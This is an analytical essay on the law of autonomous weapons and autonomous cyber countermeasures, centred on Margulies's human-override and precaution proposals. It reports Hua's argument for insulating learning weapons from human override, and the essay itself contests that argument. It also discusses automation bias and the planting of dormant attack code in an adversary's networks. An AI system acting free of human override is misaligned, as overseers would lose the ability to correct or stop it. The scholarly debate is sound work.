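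Calling the question empirical is sensible, but the evidence will be hard to get. If one strike in a thousand wrongly kills civilians, an army would need records of roughly 47,000 strikes with human review, and as many without it, to have a good chance of detecting that review had halved the rate. The strikes would also have to take place under comparable conditions, which combat rarely provides. Human Rights Watch's June 2026 briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, says that simulations and formal methods can assess AI systems only partially, and that an army cannot comply with IHL if it fields a system it does not sufficiently understand. Margulies's test therefore needs a rule for cases where nobody knows whether the machine is better. Keeping a human involved until the army can show that it is would fit a body of law that requires attackers to take precautions.

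In his 2019 chapter *The Other Side of Autonomous Weapons*, Margulies considered how artificial intelligence could instead be used to improve compliance with IHL. The editors grouped it with other chapters on precautions, which makes sense because better tools make more precautions practicable. For example, a commander whose software can compare a target's coordinates with a list of hospitals in a second would struggle to claim there was no time to check.

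But the same software lets an army attack faster. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* says that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits should not outweigh actual harm to civilians. This doesn't refute the case for using AI to check targets, but it suggests that armies will not necessarily spend the time they save on checking, so commanders would need rules for using the software.

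### Hua's case against a permanent override

Hua thinks Margulies improved on Roff and Moyes but kept too much human control. Hua accepts that an override may be logical for a simple weapon that follows fixed rules, because a supervisor can see an error developing. But a weapon that learns may choose a target for reasons no supervisor can follow. If it makes better choices than people do, a supervisor who overrules it could cause deaths.

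Hua illustrates this with two targets, X and Y. The weapon selects X, and striking it will cause ten civilian casualties. A supervisor overrides it and chooses Y, which looks more lawful because the situation resembles a familiar one, though some facts differ. Hua concludes that the duty to spare civilians would require insulating the weapon from human control. This follows only if striking Y causes more than ten casualties. The example as printed says fewer, which means the supervisor was right and the override worked as Margulies intended.

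Say, then, that Y causes fifteen, so the override leads to five additional casualties. The example still assumes that the machine was right, which a commander could not know in advance. A rule on overrides has to work across all the occasions when weapon and supervisor disagree. Suppose there are 100. In 60, the supervisor is wrong, and each override causes five additional casualties. In the other 40, the supervisor is right, and each override prevents ten. Overrides then cause 300 casualties and prevent 400, so the override is worth keeping even though the supervisor is usually wrong, but other numbers would support Hua's position.

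Hua cites AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go and surpassed human players, as evidence that machines can find what people overlook. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while in war people often disagree about whether a strike was justified even after they know the result. Hua also acknowledges that building a weapon to handle every eventuality could take an impossibly large amount of data.

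One of Hua's own remedies would help Margulies. Hua uses the term "reverse automation bias" for people's tendency to step in when a machine makes a correct choice that looks odd. To address it, Hua would test each weapon with different operators in varied battlefield conditions. Armies could use the results to teach supervisors when to leave the weapon alone, while still letting them override it.

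Hua prefers the approach of Alan Schuller, a lieutenant colonel who proposed a test of "reasonable predictability" in 2017. In Hua's account, a weapon passes if its operator can reasonably predict that it will comply with IHL, and after that nobody has to approve its attacks or be able to stop them. Programming alone can provide the necessary control, and designers can also limit the damage a weapon is physically able to do. Schuller thought near certainty was unattainable, but he also thought a standard below reasonableness would invite operators to blame faulty computers for violations. Hua would go further and require the best compliance that is feasible. Margulies, by contrast, wants a way to stop the weapon when a reasonable prediction turns out to be wrong, as some will. The quality of a prediction also depends on the goal that designers give the machine. Schuller's *Artificial Intelligence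 Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* addresses the difficulty of linking goals that a computer can measure to compliance with IHL. Proportionality, for example, is hard to turn into such a goal because it has no formula.

### Speed, shared control and compassion

Much of the recent debate concerns AI that armies already use to plan and conduct attacks. In its 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch says that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. Margulies's argument about feasibility is ambiguous on this point. It is persuasive for the crew of a ship under missile attack, who have only seconds because the enemy chose the moment. But if it also covered a commander who creates the hurry by having software produce a hundred targets an hour, an army could escape the duty to check its targets by buying a faster system.

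The briefing also warns that software meant to support human decisions can weaken human judgment, partly because people trust it too much. A supervisor who accepts every recommendation formally satisfies the override requirement but does not protect anyone. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, Margulies (2020) recognized this tendency and called for regular review of how autonomous systems perform in the field.

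Heller (2023) is more optimistic and expects machines to comply with IHL better than soldiers do. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, objects that many armed forces are combining people with machines, so it is wrong to compare one against the other. The objection also applies to Margulies's "as well or better" test, because a commander needs to know how the weapon performs both with and without a supervisor. The combination can be worse than either alone if each relies on the other to catch mistakes.

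The reply to Heller also warns of misplaced responsibility, and a permanent override could make that problem worse. Prosecutors could easily identify the officer who had three seconds to stop a strike and did not, even if the fault lay in a design decision made years earlier. Dynamic diligence is fairer to that officer if it also holds responsible the commander who decided that three seconds were enough.

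Shany (2025) suggests in *Programmed to Obey* that autonomous weapons could be incompatible with the humanitarian ethos behind IHL even if they followed all its rules. Soldiers sometimes decline to shoot an enemy whom the law allows them to kill, perhaps because he is bathing or obviously terrified. A weapon that attacked every lawful target could meet Margulies's dynamic diligence standard and still kill people whom a soldier would have spared.

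## Rules for autonomous cyber operations

Cyber operations rarely aim at people directly, so speed matters more in them than a soldier's compassion. Someone who breaks into a power grid's controls can do damage before the staff know what is happening. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, cites a Pentagon tool that inspected three million packets of network traffic a second to prevent attacks, a rate no human staff could match.

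Margulies addressed the law on autonomous cyber operations in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, a 2020 article in *International Law Studies* that he wrote for a project at NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, Estonia. His CV lists it under the title of an April 2020 draft, *Autonomous Weapons in the Cyber Domain* (Margulies 2020). The published title is more accurate, since he says in the article that a state's cyber operation may not be a weapon in the legal sense.

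Margulies's rules cover software that chooses and carries out actions without prior human approval. He thinks states need its speed but cannot rely on it to obey the law. The human override in dynamic diligence is of little use in an exchange that lasts seconds, so he assigns most of the human work to the periods before and after the operation.

### Fast software with known faults

Margulies calls the software brittle because a trivial change in its input can cause a serious mistake. Researchers made a system mistake a stop sign for a yield sign by adding a few white specks to the photograph. He argues that machines lack the sense of context that even young children have.

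His main example comes from medicine. Designers trained a model to rank pneumonia patients by how urgently they needed treatment, and it classed those who also had asthma as low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors sent these patients straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment gave them better outcomes than other patients had. Because the model learned from those outcomes, it treated the effect of good care as a sign of low risk. Researchers found the error only by comparing the model's outputs with its inputs.

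Margulies classifies this as brittleness, but it is a different and more worrying fault. The model's ranking was right for the patients in its records, and testing it on similar records would have confirmed that. The harm would have begun when a hospital followed the ranking and made asthmatics wait. A cyber agent could fail in the same way. If analysts have always shut down one kind of intrusion within minutes, before it could do much damage, software trained on those incidents might rate the intrusion harmless and let it through.

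He also finds the software biased, because people choose and label the data it learns from. An agent trained on reports about likely culprits might blame Iran for an attack that came from China, Russia or a criminal gang. The most accurate systems, neural networks, are also the hardest to explain, because they weigh too many variables for anyone to describe. The people who review their work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than its record warrants. He cites the Boeing 737 Max crashes, which are a poor example because the pilots did not trust the system that was pushing the nose down and tried unsuccessfully to counteract it.

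This was the technology of 2020, before large language models came into general use. Current models have a much broader grasp of context, and many could explain what is wrong with the asthma ranking, so the comparison with young children is out of date. Brittleness may still be a problem. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, warns that small changes in input can produce very different outputs, though he relies on a 2021 article. He also notes that many machine-learning systems can give different answers to the same input. This makes review harder, because investigators who rerun a case may not see the mistake again.

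According to Roscini, armed forces now use AI mainly to advise people, and speed causes problems in that role too. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) cites reporting on strikes against Iran which suggests that AI may shorten planning so much that lawyers review targets under severe time pressure. It also describes tools that model how damage spreads through electricity, water and telecommunications networks. If those tools work, a state will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen a cyber operation's effects.

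### Self-defense, countermeasures and proportionality

A state may use force in self-defense only against an armed attack, which most governments take to mean only the graver uses of force. Most hostile cyber operations fall well short of that. International law allows a state to respond to these with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts. According to Chatham House (2024), their aim must be to get the wrongdoing state to stop or repair its breach, not to punish it. Under the prevailing view, a state cannot take countermeasures against a gang that no state is responsible for, and many experts think countermeasures must not amount to a use of force.

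Proportionality means different things in different settings. In war, it compares expected civilian harm with military advantage. In self-defense, it mainly concerns how much force is needed to stop the attack and prevent another. A countermeasure must serve to induce compliance and be commensurate with the injury. It may therefore be unlawful because it does too much harm, even if nothing less would make a stubborn government comply.

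Margulies illustrates the limits of self-defense with two imaginary countries. If Ruritania corrupts the control system of a defense plant in Arcadia and wrecks the plant's machinery, Arcadia may do the same to several Ruritanian defense plants or temporarily cut off power to Ruritania's military, but it may not destroy Ruritania's whole power grid.

Margulies relies on the 1978 Air Services arbitration award for countermeasures. The award was one of the first to use the term "countermeasures", according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024). France had refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its route from San Francisco to Paris, and the United States threatened to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The threat went further than the French refusal, but the arbitrators did not find it clearly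 disproportionate. They said that judging proportionality "can at best be accomplished by approximation".

Margulies reads "approximation" as deference to the injured state. He argues that the word makes sense only if a countermeasure may exceed the original harm, because nobody would object to one that was plainly milder. That is a lot to infer from one word, since the arbitrators may have meant only that they could not measure harm precisely. A court can admit that without deferring to either state.

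Margulies also wants the rules to take into account how long a cyber operation lasts. Flooding a website with traffic is usually a mild measure, since the site works again when the flood stops. But a flood can last for months, and an investor who loses money because they could not sell shares during an outage does not get it back.

### Deference in return for care

Margulies would give victim states deference in the form of a "margin of appreciation", a term he borrows from the European Court of Human Rights, which uses it for the latitude governments have in applying certain rights. In his version, a victim state's response could modestly exceed the harm it suffered. Effects on connected networks are hard to predict, so a state that had to match the harm exactly would hold back to avoid exceeding it, and the aggressor would keep its advantage.

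Autonomous cyber operations could escalate a conflict quickly. Suppose two hostile states each respond with 20 percent more harm than they have just suffered. After four responses the harm has doubled, and software could carry out all four before either government met. Legally, only the injured state may take countermeasures, but both governments will probably claim that theirs is the injured state.

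Margulies would allow states the margin only if they take feasible precautions. He argues that this duty, which comes from international humanitarian law, is implicit wherever proportionality applies, and so also governs self-defense and countermeasures.

Margulies concedes that a binding duty to take precautions outside war is proposed law, though he thinks the law is moving that way. He says precautions already count as evidence. A state that studied the other side's network beforehand can cite that work as proof that any extra damage was not deliberate or careless.

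Margulies argues that the duty to take precautions is part of proportionality. He imagines a countermeasure that inconveniences civilians, and a precaution that would halve the inconvenience while giving the state the same benefit. If the state does not take the precaution, he says, the extra inconvenience is "excessive".

"Needless" would be a better word. Suppose X is a thousand people losing email for an afternoon, and the benefit is stopping an attack on a hospital network. That harm is not excessive compared with the benefit. If the state could have spared five hundred of those people without giving anything up, it should have, but proportionality is not the reason. IHL has a separate rule on precautions for this reason, so the example better supports creating a new duty than reading one into the proportionality rule.

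The evidence version faces an objection from Michael Schmitt, who directed the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 expert statement of how international law applies to cyber operations. In his chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), the book that came out of the NATO project, Schmitt explains that states take countermeasures at their own risk. If the software does excessive harm, the state has broken the law, often even when nobody could have foreseen the harm. On that view, proof of care may persuade other governments to be lenient, but it does not make an excessive response lawful. Margulies's argument therefore requires courts to accept the margin itself, which the Air Services award supports only weakly.

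Margulies relies for the binding duty on the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which says that even cyber operations below the level of force should not cause civilians unnecessary inconvenience. Gary Brown, whom Margulies thanks for comments on a draft, objected that this is American policy and that the manual should have said so. Schmitt also treats it as policy. Margulies replies that the manual states the duty without qualification, that this is consistent with his view of precautions, and that his article further supports the Pentagon's position.

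Margulies's reply does not answer the objection, because customary law depends on what states treat as binding, and a "should" in one government's manual is weak evidence of that. The *Tallinn Manual* is stronger support, since its experts called for "considerable care" and a full assessment before a countermeasure, though he concedes in a footnote that they may have been thinking mainly of evidence.

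The scope of the duty is uncertain even in war, where the duty is explicit. It applies to "attacks", and *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), the Lieber Institute's report on the NATO center's annual conference, says that the question of which cyber operations count as attacks is still unresolved.

### The four precautions

Margulies's first precaution is reconnaissance. A state must learn about an adversary's networks before any incursion, because there will be no time afterward. Margulies would require espionage where feasible, even if an agent has to enter the other country, whereas most lawyers ask whether international law permits it. If a state cannot gather the information and is not reasonably sure that its software will be precise, using the software would count as evidence of a disproportionate response.

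Coordination means that no single program or sensor decides alone. The 737 Max lacked this safeguard, and one faulty sensor was enough to push the nose down. Margulies answers the objection that cross-checking takes time by saying that computers are fast and getting faster. A harder problem is that the checks may share a weakness. Two systems that each miss 5 percent of errors will together miss only one error in 400 if their failures are unrelated, but the second system adds nothing if both learned from the same data and fail on the same cases.

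Margulies would also require a state whose countermeasure damages networks in a third country to supply a software patch afterward, where feasible, perhaps through a neutral body modeled on the Red Cross. A prompt patch would reduce the harm that counts toward proportionality, but irreversible losses would still count. In a footnote, Margulies admits that this is the least practicable of his proposals and the furthest from existing law. He suggests that states might earn the margin by meeting the other three alone.

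Review requires a state to find out why its software went wrong and to act on the findings. The treaty duty to review new weapons is much weaker, because a weapon passes if it has some lawful use. Margulies wants reviewers to be structurally independent of the chain of command and to have help from civilian engineers. They can change one input at a time to see which change alters a neural network's result, without having to put its reasoning into words. The researchers, for example, could have removed asthma from a patient's record and seen whether the ranking changed.

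None of the four gives legislators a role, which is surprising because Margulies argued in 2008 that a president could depart from the law only if he discussed it with Congress. Deeks fears that autonomous cyber tools could bring states close to armed conflict without warning, leaving legislatures to learn the facts afterward. She wants legislatures to build technical expertise and consider setting limits by statute. Her proposal would suit Margulies's scheme, since so many of its decisions come before any incursion.

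### Arcadia's software in Pacifica's networks

Margulies applies his rules to two more imaginary rivals. Arcadia plants autonomous software in the government networks of Pacifica. The software monitors those networks and, when it detects that Pacifica has begun a cyberattack, responds with attacks of similar scale and duration. Without it, Arcadia might have wrongly blamed Ruritania. Margulies concludes that Arcadia must plant the software if it feasibly can, and must try again with a newer version if Pacifica finds and removes it.

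Margulies calls spying an international public good because states that know each other's capabilities respond more accurately, but he limits this defense to spying that "merely involves exfiltration of data", which means copying information out. The defense does not cover Arcadia's software, which can also attack. If Pacifica's engineers found the software, they might have no way of knowing that it was set to attack only if Pacifica struck first.

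Arcadia also cannot call the planting a countermeasure, because Pacifica has not yet done anything wrong. One government's official position, reproduced on NATO CCDCOE's cyber law website, is that the law of state responsibility cannot justify placing "logic bombs" in another state's networks before a wrongful act. A logic bomb is code that lies dormant until a condition triggers it, which describes Arcadia's software well. Arcadia could still argue that dormant code breaks no rule and so needs no justification. That argument depends on whether entering another state's networks violates its sovereignty, and Margulies expressly takes no side in that dispute.

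The duty would also bind Pacifica, so each government would have to keep software capable of attack inside the other's networks, and one false alarm could start an exchange of attacks that neither had chosen. A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. It would let Arcadia's software in Pacifica observe and report, and require any response to come from systems at home. Arcadia would respond somewhat more slowly, but it would still know whom to blame, and the software would be consistent with Margulies's own defense of spying.

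He did not make that change in "A Moment in Time", his shorter chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga's book. The chapter keeps the Arcadia example, including the attacking software, but drops the limit by leaving out the passage defending espionage that only extracts data. Its main addition is that a state must have its repair plan ready before an incursion and must already have used the results of past reviews to train the software. This makes the duty easier to check, because whether a government has such a plan on the day of the incursion is a yes-or-no question.

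The chapter also offers a new argument for the margin. The International Criminal Court's statute makes an attack a war crime only if the attacker knew that civilian harm would be "clearly excessive", whereas Additional Protocol I bans harm that is merely "excessive". Margulies thinks this gap lets commanders act without fear of second-guessing, and he wants similar leeway for countermeasures. But the margin is supposed to protect states, and the gap protects individuals from criminal punishment. A state bound by the protocol still breaks the law if its attack is excessive but not clearly so.

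Other writers doubt that software can make these legal judgments. Roscini thinks AI may help spot an incoming attack, but that necessity and proportionality depend too much on context to translate easily into code. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a paper for the same NATO center, Stroppa calls autonomous self-defense and countermeasures "highly problematic". She thinks current software cannot tell whether an operation is unlawful, which state is responsible or how strong a response should be.

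Margulies's precautions help with the last two problems but do little for the first, which his own view of espionage makes worse. If copying data is lawful and damaging a network is not, the software has to distinguish espionage from sabotage, and both may begin with the same kind of break-in. Stroppa would let states use autonomous tools, cautiously, only for retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as refusing traffic from another country's servers. A state that did this by mistake would owe an apology but would not have broken the law.
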